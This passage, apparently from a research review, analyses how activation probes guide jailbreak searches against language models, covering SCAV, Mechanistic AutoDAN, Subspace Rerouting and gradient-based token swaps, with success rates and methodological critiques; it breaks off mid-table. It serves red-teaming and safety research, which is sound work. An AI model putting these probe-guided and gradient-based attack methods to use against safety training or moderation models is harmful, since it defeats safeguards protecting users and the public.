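The easiest label to get is whether a prompt is harmful or harmless, because it comes with the dataset and doesn't require running the model. Its weakness is that the search drifts towards innocuous prompts, as described earlier.

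Labeling prompts as refused or answered requires running the model and classifying its replies. For plain requests, this gives almost the same labels as sorting by harm, but the labels differ on borderline cases. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested harmless prompts that sound alarming. The model refused 59% of them, while a probe for harmfulness gave them an average score of only 0.23. Most of these prompts would be positive examples for training a refusal probe, but all of them would be negative examples for training a harm probe.

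A probe's name doesn't always make clear which label it was trained on. Collu and colleagues call their classes "refusable" and "compliant", but they took the labels from the source datasets, not from each model's replies. They acknowledge that one model may answer a prompt that another refuses. Their probe is therefore closer to a harmfulness probe than the word "refusal" suggests.

Kirch and colleagues used a third label, whether a jailbreak attempt succeeded or failed, which is closest to what an attacker wants. Their grader counts a reply as a success if it carries out the request, even with a warning attached, but not if it is vague or incoherent. Topic is also less of a problem, because all the prompts are harmful and each request appears under every attack method. The drawback is that the label requires successful jailbreaks before the search has found any. On Llama 3.2 3B, the median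 method succeeded 2% of the time and the best one 14%, so a balanced training set has to leave out most of the failures. The probe may also learn to recognise the attack method instead of success, as the previous section explained.

The fourth label is whether a prompt that works on one model also works on others. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used this label for copies of a model fine-tuned for different tasks.

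The range of topics in the training data probably matters more for a harmfulness probe than for a refusal probe. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A harmfulness probe trained mostly on one category is therefore likely to guide a search badly in the others, and a probe trained on real refusals should be less affected.

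### Topic and style

Harmful and harmless requests differ in more than harm. Chen, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, explain that researchers would ideally compare harmful requests that a model follows with harmful requests that it refuses. A well-aligned model follows very few harmful requests, so researchers compare harmful requests with harmless ones instead, which introduces other differences. Chen and colleagues note that the same data could just as well train a classifier to judge ethics or to tell cakes from bombs.

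In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate a probe can be by relying on such differences. They trained probes on the last token's activation in seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of task, mostly above 95%.

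The team then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each test prompt with something innocent while preserving its grammar and length. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the same innocent prompts to no longer follow the original phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. In a separate test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as questions about killing a computer process.

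The probes did worst on harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets. Probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset recognised between 0% and 43% of these prompts. The lowest scores came from probes trained with forbidden questions as the harmful examples and mostly commands as the harmless ones. These probes may simply have learned to tell questions from commands, which would explain the low scores, since the prompts in the two unfamiliar harmful datasets are also mostly commands.

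Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn surface patterns rather than harmfulness. Their experiments support this for probes trained on ordinary mixtures of public datasets. They don't rule out a signal for harm in the activations, because the training sets didn't favor such a signal over an easier one. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a probe whose scores barely depended on trigger words, averaging 0.983 on harmful prompts that contained them and 0.982 on those that didn't. But all of those prompts came from a single collection, so the probe could still have relied on their common phrasing.

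Accuracy may also exaggerate the problem for a search, which uses only the ranking of scores. If every score on a new dataset shifts downwards, accuracy at a fixed threshold can collapse while the ranking stays the same. The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite an earlier study by Fomin in which AUC fell by 8 to 16 points on unfamiliar datasets, much less than the drops in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found. Fomin's study also found that the probes' use of dataset-specific features did not cause the drop. David and Fomin still don't claim that their own probes detect harmfulness. AUC also measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, which is easier than ranking 100 versions of the same harmful request,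 as a search requires.

Researchers have tried to remove the confounds from the training data. Winninger and colleagues paired each harmful sentence with a harmless edit of it, such as a request about breaking into a government database with one about protecting it. This keeps topic and phrasing nearly constant within each pair. Collu and colleagues rewrote prompts in the style of the opposite class for a similar purpose.

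*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) filters the prompts instead of rewriting them. Its harmful pool began with 161,430 prompts. In each round, a word-based classifier tried to separate them from harmless ones, and the researchers kept the half on which it did worst. After further checks, 13,527 remained. A probe trained on such a pool could not separate harmful from harmless prompts well by vocabulary alone. But the harmful labels come from the source dataset and were not checked individually, and a filter that keeps the prompts most like harmless ones will also tend to keep harmless prompts that were mislabeled as harmful.

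### SCAV

Guiding a prompt search with a probe predates Mechanistic AutoDAN. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called Safety Concept Activation Vector (SCAV). A concept activation vector, an idea from older interpretability work, is the direction perpendicular to a linear boundary between examples with and without some concept. SCAV applies this to safety with a logistic probe of the form given earlier, where P(e) is the estimated probability that the model treats an instruction with activation e as malicious.

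On Llama 2 and Vicuna, the probe's test accuracy passed 95% at the tenth or eleventh layer and 98% in the last layers. It was much lower on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model without safety training. Xu and colleagues infer that aligned models begin to represent safety at around the tenth layer. The comparison with Alpaca is the best evidence that their probe detects more than wording, since Alpaca processes the same words. Alpaca's low accuracy is still slightly puzzling, because a classifier based on word counts can easily separate prompts of this kind. Perhaps the last token's activation retains mainly what the model needs to begin its reply, which in an aligned model includes whether to refuse.

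For the experiments that edit activations, the 140 malicious training instructions came from two existing collections and GPT-4 wrote all 140 safe ones, so a probe could have separated the classes by authorship. The classes were so far apart that a probe fitted to a single random pair of instructions classified 93% to 97% of the test instructions correctly at the later layers. Any consistent difference between the collected instructions and GPT-4's could have produced this accuracy.

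Xu and colleagues used the probe in two ways. The first edits activations directly, with the smallest shift that brings P below a chosen threshold. The shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so the shift runs along w, and its size follows from a formula. A prompt offers no such control, because an activation can only go where some actual text puts it. For prompts, the team therefore searched for a text S that minimises

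P(e_S) × ‖e_S − e‖.

Here e is the last-layer activation for the request alone, and e_S is the activation when the request is combined with S. The first factor is meant to make the attack effective, and the second to keep the model's replies coherent by limiting the disturbance to it. The search uses AutoDAN's genetic algorithm, with this product replacing the target string's probability as the objective.

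The team tested the prompts on 50 requests from each of the AdvBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell below gives the share of requests that received a relevant answer, then the share that received one useful enough to act on.

| Model | Benchmark | AutoDAN | GCG | SCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AdvBench | 22% / 14% | 32% / 10% | 60% / 44% |
| Llama 2 7B | StrongREJECT | 26% / 10% | 26% / 16% | 46% / 40% |
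| Llama 2 13B | AdvBench | 18% / 14% | 24% / 10% | 46% / 28% |
| Llama 2 13B | StrongREJECT | 20% / 16% | 18% / 16% | 48% / 46% |

The comparison with AutoDAN is the most informative because the two methods share a search algorithm and differ mainly in the objective. In all four comparisons, SCAV got answers to more of the 50 requests than AutoDAN did, by 10 to 19 requests (20 to 38 percentage points), so the difference is probably not due to chance. The table does not show how much of the gain comes from the probe and how much from the distance term, or whether either objective does much better than picking candidates at random.

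Tan and colleagues later used both methods to optimise prompts on eight chat models, and counted the prompts that worked both on the original model and on copies fine-tuned for other tasks. SCAV scored higher than AutoDAN on seven of the eight. The gap was wide on Llama 2 7B (28% against 6%) and Llama 2 13B (26% against 3%), but small on Qwen 7B (54% against 52%), and AutoDAN was slightly ahead on DeepSeek 7B (79% against 76%). Tan and colleagues therefore also found the advantage that Xu and colleagues measured on Llama 2, but Llama 2 appears to be a favourable case for SCAV.

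Xu and colleagues also tried their Llama 2 prompts on GPT-4, whose activations they could not read. On AdvBench, prompts from the 7-billion-parameter model got relevant answers to 66% of requests, compared with 28% for AutoDAN's. On StrongREJECT they did no better than AutoDAN's (20% against 22%), though prompts from the 13-billion-parameter model did somewhat better (26% against 18%). SCAV's malicious training examples came partly from AdvBench, which may have helped it on that benchmark, although the test requests were different.

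The reported figures for GPT-4 are also inconsistent. For prompts from the 13-billion-parameter model on AdvBench, the paper gives the share of relevant answers as 48% in one place and 66% in another, while the share rated useful is 60% in both. Useful answers should be a subset of relevant ones, so 66% is more plausible. A higher figure, 78%, comes from trying both Llama models' prompts on each request and counting the better result, which gives the attack two chances. The evidence for transfer to GPT-4 is therefore fairly strong on one benchmark and weak on the other.

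### A worked example

A probe with two inputs shows how SCAV's product behaves. Let w = (2, 1) and b = −1, and let the request alone have the activation e = (1.5, 0.5). Then z = 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, and P is 0.92. A search produces three candidates:

| Candidate | Activation | P | Distance from e | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
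| B | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.38 | 1.36 | 0.51 |
| C | (−1.5, −1.5) | 0.004 | 3.61 | 0.015 |

C scores best of the three candidates, with a product about 35 times smaller than B's. It is nearly three times as far from the original as B, but its P is more than 90 times smaller. Well past the boundary, P shrinks exponentially while distance grows only linearly, so the distance term barely penalizes a candidate like C. C's activation may have moved so far because the added text has drowned out the request.

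The distance term has more effect on movement at right angles to w, which doesn't change the probe's score. A candidate at (1.2, −1.9) differs from B only in this direction, so it has the same P. But it lies 2.42 from the original, so its product is 0.91 and it ranks behind B. The distance term therefore discourages changes that don't affect the probe's score, but not large changes that lower it.

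The first row shows another problem. The objective as printed is zero, its lowest possible value, when nothing is added to the prompt, so the unaltered request gets a perfect score despite a P of 0.92. Candidates very close to it also score well. As an activation moves from e straight towards the boundary and past it, the product rises to a peak of about 0.57 at a distance of about 1, then falls. A search that started from the unaltered request would be driven back to it. SCAV probably avoids this because AutoDAN's algorithm starts from a long, hand-written jailbreak prompt, which puts the first candidates well away from e.

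Xu and colleagues considered adding the terms instead, as distance + λP. They preferred the product because it needs no λ and treats equal percentage changes in the two factors as equally important. In the example, the sum would select B for any λ between about 2.5 and 6, the unaltered request for smaller values, and C for larger ones. An additive penalty can therefore keep a search at a moderate distance, but only if someone finds a suitable λ.

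The product also has a hidden setting, the scale of w and b. Doubling both leaves the boundary and every classification unchanged, but the products for A, B and C become 0.70, 0.37 and less than 0.0001. The length of w depends on how strongly the fitting procedure penalises large weights, so the balance between P and distance also depends on that penalty.

### Low scores without answers

Neither form of the objective checks whether the model has answered the request. Winninger and colleagues encountered this problem when they used their probes to alter prompts about bombs. The models often discussed bombs, but ended up writing Python classes with names like "Bomb" or "Explosion". The probes' training data, taken from AdvBench, contained many requests about hacking and few about subjects such as explosives. The search had found prompts that the probes classed as harmless, and the models responded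 to them as harmless programming questions.

A low score at one layer may also rise again at later layers. When Xu and colleagues edited the activations of Llama 2 7B at layer 10 alone, P fell there and then climbed over the following layers, as if those layers were restoring the information from what remained. Editing several neighbouring layers together prevented this. SCAV's prompt objective uses the last layer, so no later layer can undo the change before the first token of the reply, but every candidate has to pass through the whole model. An objective that uses a middle layer saves time but loses this protection. Even a last-layer score at the end of the prompt covers only the start of the reply. *HARC* found that signs of harmfulness can reappear in the activations while a model writes its answer, after a prompt that showed none.

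Xu and colleagues also report the average P and the share of requests answered for several attacks, and present the figures as evidence that attacks with a lower P succeed more often. Over the full range, the figures support this. On Llama 2 7B, two prompt-based attacks left P at around 70% and got answers to 22% to 28% of requests, while the methods that edit activations brought P to 10% or below and got answers to at least 72%.

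Among the methods with low scores, a lower score sometimes went with fewer answers. RepE and JRE are two earlier techniques for editing activations. On AdvBench, RepE left P at 10% and got answers to 90% of requests. JRE lowered P to 0.04% but got answers to only 76%, and 70% of its replies had language flaws such as repetition, compared with 44% for RepE. RepE also got more answers than JRE on the 13-billion-parameter model, despite a higher P. JRE's edits probably damaged the text as they lowered the score. These figures are averages over edits, so they don't prove that prompts behave the same way, but they resemble the results for the target string on Vicuna, where a bad score predicted failure but a good score didn't distinguish success from failure.

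## Selecting candidate prompts by probe score

Mechanistic AutoDAN, which Collu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, ranks candidate prompts by the probe's score alone, without SCAV's distance term. They measured how often this worked and how much time it saved. On two of their three models, they also tried continuing the search from the candidates with the highest predicted probability of refusal instead, and this worked about as well.

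### How the search works

Mechanistic AutoDAN keeps AutoDAN's hand-written starting prompt and genetic algorithm, and produces variants largely by swapping words for synonyms. To score each variant, it runs only the first l layers of the model, a *partial forward pass*, and applies the probe to the last token's activation, whereas AutoDAN has to run the whole model. The best-ranked variants shape the next round. The full model also answers the best of them, and GPT-5-mini judges the reply. The search ends at the first success or after a set number of rounds. Because the probe only filters variants before this slower test, a bad ranking adds rounds but can't by itself produce a false success.

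Layer 10 doesn't depend on layers 11 and up, so the software can stop there when the probe reads layer 10. In a model with L layers, scoring a candidate with a probe at layer l takes roughly l/L of the computation of a full pass, or 10/64 = 16% for layer 10 of Qwen 3.6 27B. Passes through the target model look like the right place to reduce computation, since *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that they account for nearly all the computation in each step of a random search over prompts.

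Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Alignment*, had already attacked part of a model instead of the whole. They kept the first half of Llama 2, attached a classifier trained to predict the full model's refusals, and searched for prompts that the classifier predicted the model would not refuse. Of these prompts, 70% succeeded on the full model, compared with 22% for a direct attack. The search took 350 seconds per prompt instead of 850. Unlike Mechanistic AutoDAN, which returns to the full model in every round, their search runs entirely on the truncated model.

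### The probes

Collu and colleagues started with 3,620 harmful prompts from five public collections and harmless ones from the Alpaca instruction set. They removed harmful prompts that didn't provoke refusals, then added the style-swapped rewrites described earlier, which brought the total to nearly 10,000 prompts. They used 70% for training and split the rest equally between validation and test sets.

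A linear probe and a small neural network were trained at every layer. The best linear probes in the first half of each model were 99.3% accurate on Llama 3.2 3B (layer 10), 99.2% on Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B (layer 17) and 99.5% on Qwen 3.6 27B (layer 32). Each made 7 to 12 errors on about 1,500 test prompts. The neural networks were at most 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probes.

The harmful collections contain plain requests, whereas every candidate in the search is a request embedded in a long jailbreak prompt. Test accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe ranks the candidates. However, the attacked requests come from AutoDAN's benchmark, which is based on AdvBench, one of the five training collections. Some of them were probably in the probes' training data, which should help the probes if it has any effect.

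### Success and speed on the 27-billion-parameter model

The starting prompt alone never succeeded on Qwen 3.6 27B. The searches did much better, except those guided by layer 1. The last column below is calculated from the success rates and the average number of rounds.

| Method | Success | Search time per round | Total time per request | Rounds per request | Successes per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
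| AutoDAN | 89% | 17.4 s | 868 s | 19.6 | 4.5 |
| Linear probe, layer 1 | 32% | 1.5 s | 1,176 s | 42.0 | 0.8 |
| Linear probe, layer 10 | 82% | 4.8 s | 754 s | 23.3 | 3.5 |
| Linear probe, layer 32 | 73% | 8.2 s | 1,000 s | 28.6 | 2.6 |
| Neural network, layer 1 | 28% | 1.5 s | 1,152 s | 41.3 | 0.7 |
| Neural network, layer 10 | 79% | 4.3 s | 770 s | 24.4 | 3.2 |
| Neural network, layer 29 | 82% | 7.1 s | 837 s | 24.5 | 3.4 |

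Collu and colleagues report that the layer-10 probes cut search time per round by 60% to 72%. The 60% appears to be a mistake. The main results list 7.05 seconds for the neural network at layer 10, identical to the entry for layer 29, but the appendix lists 4.33 seconds, which fits the total times better and implies a cut of 75%.

Total time fell much less than search time, which covers producing and scoring candidates but not writing and judging the replies. Those steps took about 27 seconds per round under every method. An average round lasted 44 seconds with AutoDAN and 32 with the layer-10 linear probe, but the probe search needed 19% more rounds, so the average request took only 13% less time. Times also varied widely between requests, with standard deviations of 722 seconds for AutoDAN and 534 for the probe, so the 13% difference could be due to chance. Collu and colleagues accept this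 and present their method as comparable to AutoDAN overall, not faster.

On the two smaller models, the search step took only about an eighth of each AutoDAN round, which left little time to save. Probes at layers 1 and 2 cut the search time by half or more. But on Llama, all eight probe configurations in the appendix took longer per request than AutoDAN on average (45 to 69 seconds, compared with 43). On Qwen3Guard, the layer-1 probes reduced the average time per request from 139 seconds to about 85.

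Each success rate comes from 100 requests, so the 95% confidence intervals are fairly wide, at about 73% to 88% for the layer-10 linear probe and 81% to 94% for AutoDAN. The data can't show whether the probe matches AutoDAN or does somewhat worse. The main text and the appendix also give success rates that differ by about three points for some Llama configurations, perhaps because they come from separate runs.

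The judge was also lenient. It was given at most the first 100 to 150 tokens of a reply and was instructed to count a reply that was heading towards harmful information. This may have favoured AutoDAN, which selects prompts for agreeable openings. False positives are especially harmful in this kind of search because a single one ends the search as a success. They must have been rare on the 27B model, since each layer-1 search ran for more than 4,000 rounds in total and recorded only 28 or 32 successes. The results for the smaller models don't allow the same check.

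### The reversal test

A search that tries many variants may succeed by chance, whatever rule selects them, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the probe's ranking helped. To test whether it did, Collu and colleagues reversed the ranking on the two smaller models, making the search prefer high scores. If low-scoring prompts are better, the reversed search should do worse.

| Model | Probe | Normal direction | Reversed |
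|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Linear, layer 1 | 96% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Linear, layer 10 | 96% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Linear, layer 14 | 92% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Neural network, layer 1 | 96% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Neural network, layer 11 | 94% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Neural network, layer 14 | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Linear, layer 1 | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Linear, layer 17 | 87% | 89% |
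| Qwen3Guard 4B | Neural network, layer 1 | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Neural network, layer 17 | 82% | 89% |

The average in both directions was 95% on Llama and 90% on Qwen3Guard. According to the paper's text, no Llama result changed by more than 5 points, but the layer-14 linear probe did 7 points better in reverse. AutoDAN itself scored 100% on Llama and 87% on Qwen3Guard, and the starting prompt without any search scored 34% and 4%.

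Let q be the probability that the probe correctly orders two variants of the same request, putting the one more likely to get help first. The reversed probe orders them correctly with probability 1 − q. If selecting prompts with either probe gives equal results, then either q is close to 0.5, so the ranking is no better than chance, or these models are so easy to jailbreak that the ranking hardly affects the final result.

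The second possibility is serious because small chances add up over many rounds. On Llama, the search with the layer-1 linear probe succeeded in about one round in 13, or 8%. If rounds were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 rounds would be 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or 98.5%. A much better ranking that doubled the chance per round to 16% would raise this only to 99.98%, a difference too small to detect with 100 requests. However, the average number of rounds needed for a success would fall from 12.5 to about 6. The number of rounds is therefore a much more sensitive measure, but Collu and colleagues report only the final success rates for their reversed searches.

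They conclude that synonym substitution and the genetic search account for much of the success on the smaller models. An independent study, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), suggests that even the genetic search may add little. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues saved AutoDAN's candidate at every step and sampled many replies to each. Later candidates did hardly better than the first on three of four models, the exception being a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers. On Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN succeeded on 71% of requests with one reply per request and on 96% with 50. Human labellers agreed with only 54% to 59% of the judge's positive verdicts, but correcting for this still leaves success rates of 57% and 95%.

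Beyer and colleagues also found that one step of AutoDAN's search takes hundreds of times as much computation as sampling one more reply. Repeated sampling is therefore a strong alternative even to a search that uses a quarter as much computation as AutoDAN. Collu and colleagues' baseline, the starting prompt without any search, doesn't test this, because it apparently gets one attempt per request while the searches get dozens. A fairer baseline would sample the starting prompt as many times as the searches make attempts, or choose variants at random.

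### Evidence that selection changes the prompts

The transfer results are some evidence that the probe has an effect on the smaller models. Collu and colleagues took the prompts found on each model and tried them on the other two. The ranges below cover the linear probe and the neural network.

| Found on | Tried on | AutoDAN | Layer 1 | Layer 10 or 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 34% | 42–49% | 17–31% |
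| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3.6 27B | 15% | 24–30% | 9–10% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 41–48% | 76–81% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen 3.6 27B | 15% | 10–19% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 32–43% | 72–74% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 27% | 4–5% | 49–50% |

The layer-1 probes had slightly higher success rates on Qwen3Guard than the layer-10 probes (93% to 96% against 84% to 89%), but their prompts worked far less often on Llama. The choice of probe evidently affected which prompts the search found, although this wasn't apparent from the success rates on Qwen3Guard. Without transfer results for the reversed searches, it is unclear whether a lower probe score makes a prompt transfer better. The difference could have another cause, such as the number of rounds a prompt went through before it succeeded.

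Collu and colleagues suggest that middle layers represent refusal in a way that is less specific to one model. The prompts found on the two Qwen models fit this explanation, but those found on Llama show the opposite pattern, where layer 1 does better than the middle layers.

### No reversal on the largest model

Collu and colleagues argue that the probe matters most on Qwen 3.6 27B, where random variation is less likely to succeed. It is also the only model for which they report no reversed search, because they had to rent hardware for it and could not afford the full set of experiments.

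The evidence is a comparison between layers. With the same procedure, the search succeeded on 28% to 32% of requests when guided by layer-1 probes and on 79% to 82% when guided by layer-10 probes. A gap of about 50 points is far too large to be chance, so on this model it matters which candidates the search keeps. But the comparison doesn't include random selection. The layer-1 probes may have done worse than random, for example by favouring variants whose wording had drifted unhelpfully, and random selection might then do as well as the layer-10 probes.

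A reversed search with the layer-10 probe would help to show whether the probe's ranking matters. If success stayed near 80%, the ranking would be irrelevant here too, but if success fell sharply, the ranking would have to contain information about which prompts work. A third search with random selection would then show how much of the difference comes from the normal ranking helping and how much from the reversed ranking hurting.

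### Why probe accuracy did not identify the best layer

Collu and colleagues first planned to use the layer with the highest test accuracy, but accuracy proved a poor guide. On the 27B model, the linear probe was 96.7% accurate at layer 10 and 99.5% at layer 32, or about 50 errors against 7. The less accurate probe had the higher success rate, 82% against 73%. The order was reversed for the neural networks, with 79% at layer 10 and 82% at layer 29. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, and greater accuracy brought no clear benefit.

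Probe accuracy was largely similar across the later layers but differed at layer 1, where the linear probes were 88% to 89% accurate on all three models. Despite this nearly identical accuracy, success rates with the layer 1 probes were 96% on Llama, 93% on Qwen3Guard and 32% on the 27B model. At layer 1, the last token has gathered information from the rest of the prompt only once, so the probe is probably responding mostly to vocabulary. Vocabulary is enough to separate most harmful requests from harmless ones, but not necessarily to predict which rewording of a request a model will answer.

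The underlying problem is that the accuracy test and the search depend on different parts of the score. Write the probe's score for variant j of request i as

zᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ is the average over all variants of the request and bᵢⱼ is how far this variant departs from it. Test accuracy depends mainly on aᵢ, which differs greatly between harmful and harmless requests. When the search compares two variants of one request, aᵢ cancels out and only the difference in bᵢⱼ remains. A probe could therefore be 99.5% accurate even if bᵢⱼ were pure noise, and it would then be useless for ranking.

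An accuracy threshold doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues edit only layers where the probe is more than 90% accurate, but on the 27B model that rule would exclude only layer 1 and admit the other 63. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured how tightly the two classes cluster, using the *silhouette score*

s = (d_inter − d_intra) / max(d_inter, d_intra),

where d_intra is a prompt's average distance to others in its own class and d_inter its average distance to the other class. The score peaked partway through the models and then declined, so it does distinguish between layers that have similar accuracy. But it also compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, and could miss differences between variants for the same reason.

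Research on evolutionary search offers a more relevant measure. In that field, a *surrogate* is a substitute for a test that takes much more compute. In *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025) studied how accurate a surrogate has to be. They built artificial surrogates that ordered two candidates correctly with a fixed probability, the q of the reversal test, and used them on numerical test problems. When the surrogate was used only to choose which candidates to test in full, results improved steadily as q rose. When the search ran for many rounds on surrogate scores alone, it made little progress at q = 0.5, improved markedly from 0.6, and usually gained little beyond 0.8. A perfect surrogate was sometimes slightly worse than an imperfect one, possibly because occasional errors kept the candidates more varied.

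Mechanistic AutoDAN is closer to the second arrangement. A judged success ends the search, but a judged failure doesn't change how the next round is ranked. If the numerical results carry over to prompts, a layer-10 probe with q around 0.7 could be useful, and one with q at 0.5 would not be. Researchers could estimate q directly by sampling replies to pairs of variants of the same request and measuring the fraction of pairs in which the lower-scoring variant gets help more often.

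### A safety classifier among the targets

Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B, one of the two models in the reversal test, is an odd choice because it is a moderation model, which other systems use to check prompts and replies. Its developers took an instruction-tuned Qwen 3 model and trained it further on 1.19 million labelled examples (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). According to Qwen's model card, when asked to check a dangerous request it returns a safety rating and a category, such as "Unsafe" and "Violent", which is neither a refusal nor an answer. Qwen's announcement describes the model's chat template as designed specifically for this task.

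Qwen3Guard must therefore have sometimes written ordinary replies for a judge to find disallowed help in them. Perhaps Collu and colleagues ran it without its moderation template, or the long jailbreak prompts made it depart from its usual format. In either case, the success rate measures what remains of a chat model's behaviour after retraining for another purpose. Harmful and harmless prompts should also be unusually easy for probes to separate in this model, since the additional training taught it that distinction.

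The three models differ in family and purpose as well as size, and the largest writes out its reasoning before it answers. Any of these differences could explain why layer-1 probes failed only on the largest, which weakens the claim that probes become more useful as models grow.

AutoDAN also succeeded on at least 87% of requests on all three models, so a better ranking had little room to improve the results. Liu and colleagues report that AutoDAN's genetic algorithm does poorly on Llama 2 with a robust system prompt, and liken this to a vanishing gradient, where a search no longer gets a usable signal about which way to move. This setting would be a harder and more informative test of a probe, which would have to supply the signal that the target string's probability does not.

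## Using the probe's gradient to change the prompt

Mechanistic AutoDAN uses a probe only to choose between variants that synonym swaps have already produced, but the same probe can also help produce them. Its output changes smoothly with the activation, and the activation changes smoothly with the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, so we can use the gradient to estimate how changing each token would affect the output. Winninger and colleagues built Subspace Rerouting on this estimate. The probe version of their method succeeded on 80% to 91% of requests to four small models, but only when it targeted several layers. When it targeted a single middle layer, the search achieved the desired probe output every time, but the model still refused.

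### From the probe back to the tokens

Subspace Rerouting adds a few tokens to a request, normally at the end, and changes only those. Linear probes at several layers read the last token's activation. If pₗ is the probability of "harmful" according to the probe at layer l, the search minimises

J = −Σₗ αₗ log(1 − pₗ),

where αₗ is that layer's weight. A layer adds almost nothing to J when its probe is confident that the prompt is harmless, and its contribution grows without limit as pₗ approaches 1. The paper prints the same formula but defines p as the probability of "harmless". With that definition, minimising J would make prompts look more harmful, so the printed definition must be a slip.

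The derivative of layer l's term with respect to its activation is

αₗ pₗ wₗ,

where wₗ is the list of probe weights. The quickest way to lower J is therefore to push the activation in the direction opposite to the weights. The factor pₗ gives most of the influence to layers whose probes still report harm. If the search minimised the sum of the probabilities instead, the factor would be pₗ(1 − pₗ), and a layer stuck at 0.99 would have about a hundredth of the influence.

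An attacker can't set activations through a prompt, so the search has to translate this push into a change of tokens. Most of this translation is done by backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks. It starts from the probe's weights and applies the chain rule backward through layer l and each layer below it, down to the input. This gives a gradient Gᵢ for each added token i, which describes how J would respond to small changes in that token's vector. The software can skip layers above the highest probe because they don't affect the gradient.

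The final step is from vectors to words. A model stores one vector for each token in its vocabulary and looks up the right one. A lookup has no derivative, but Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out that it gives the same result as multiplying the table of vectors by a list that is 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. This multiplication does have a derivative. If E_u is the vector of the current token and E_v that of a possible replacement, the estimated effect of the swap on J is

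(E_v − E_u) · Gᵢ.

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every adjustable position. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced the idea, using it to swap single characters and fool text classifiers, and GCG later used it with a target string.

The estimate is only a rough guide, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and swapping a token is a large change. If the current token is at (0, 0) and the gradient there is (1, 0), replacing it with a token at (−1, 0) should lower J by 1, and replacing it with one at (−2, 5) should lower J by 2. The second swap looks better, but it moves more than five times as far, mostly in a direction where the local slope is zero and may not stay zero. *TAO-Attack* (2026) criticises GCG's ranking for this reason, since a token can score well by being far away even if it lies in a poor direction.

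Like GCG, Subspace Rerouting therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then chooses among them by their true J. It also stores other good candidates to return to when progress stalls. The starting text still matters a great deal in such searches. When Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to find text that activates a chosen feature, runs from different starting texts often ended with very different losses.

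Since the gradient is only a guide, a rough version of it may be good enough. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skip the backward pass and predict the gradient from activations with a linear formula. With the predicted gradient, a one-step attack on Qwen 3 4B succeeded 6.8% of the time instead of 12.6%, but ran about 12 times as fast. That attack changes the input vectors directly and produces no text, so it avoids the problem of jumps.

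Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, delay the choice of single tokens. In their Soft-GCG, each position starts as a weighted blend of all tokens, which the search can adjust smoothly, and gradually sharpens into one token. On Llama 2 7B, Soft-GCG was about 33 times as fast as GCG and had a higher success rate, though the team counted any response without refusal phrases as a success. Soft-GCG still optimizes toward a target string, but the blending does not depend on that objective.

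### Probe, steering and attention targets

Winninger and colleagues tried three kinds of target. The probe version uses J as above. The steering version uses the refusal direction r at each layer and tries to reproduce with a prompt what an edit to the activations would do. If h* is the activation for the unaltered request and h the activation with the added tokens, it minimises

Σₗ αₗ [ (1 + a) rₗ·h*ₗ − rₗ·hₗ ]².

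When a is −1, the target component along r is zero, and when a is −2, it is the original component with its sign reversed. Another term penalises changes perpendicular to r, but the researchers found that it made little difference.

The attention version targets individual attention heads. Arditi and colleagues had seen a successful suffix draw the attention of certain heads away from the request, and Winninger and colleagues saw the same in their examples. Winninger and colleagues tried increasing the share of attention that such heads pay to the added tokens. They also tried shrinking the heads' outputs, which worked slightly better and produced the results below. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports more success using attention to supplement GCG's usual objective. Adding a term that rewards this diversion of attention produced suffixes that worked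 on a wider range of requests.

The comparison covered four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The baseline was nanoGCG, an improved implementation of GCG.

| Model | Probe | Steering | Attention | GCG | Unaltered request |
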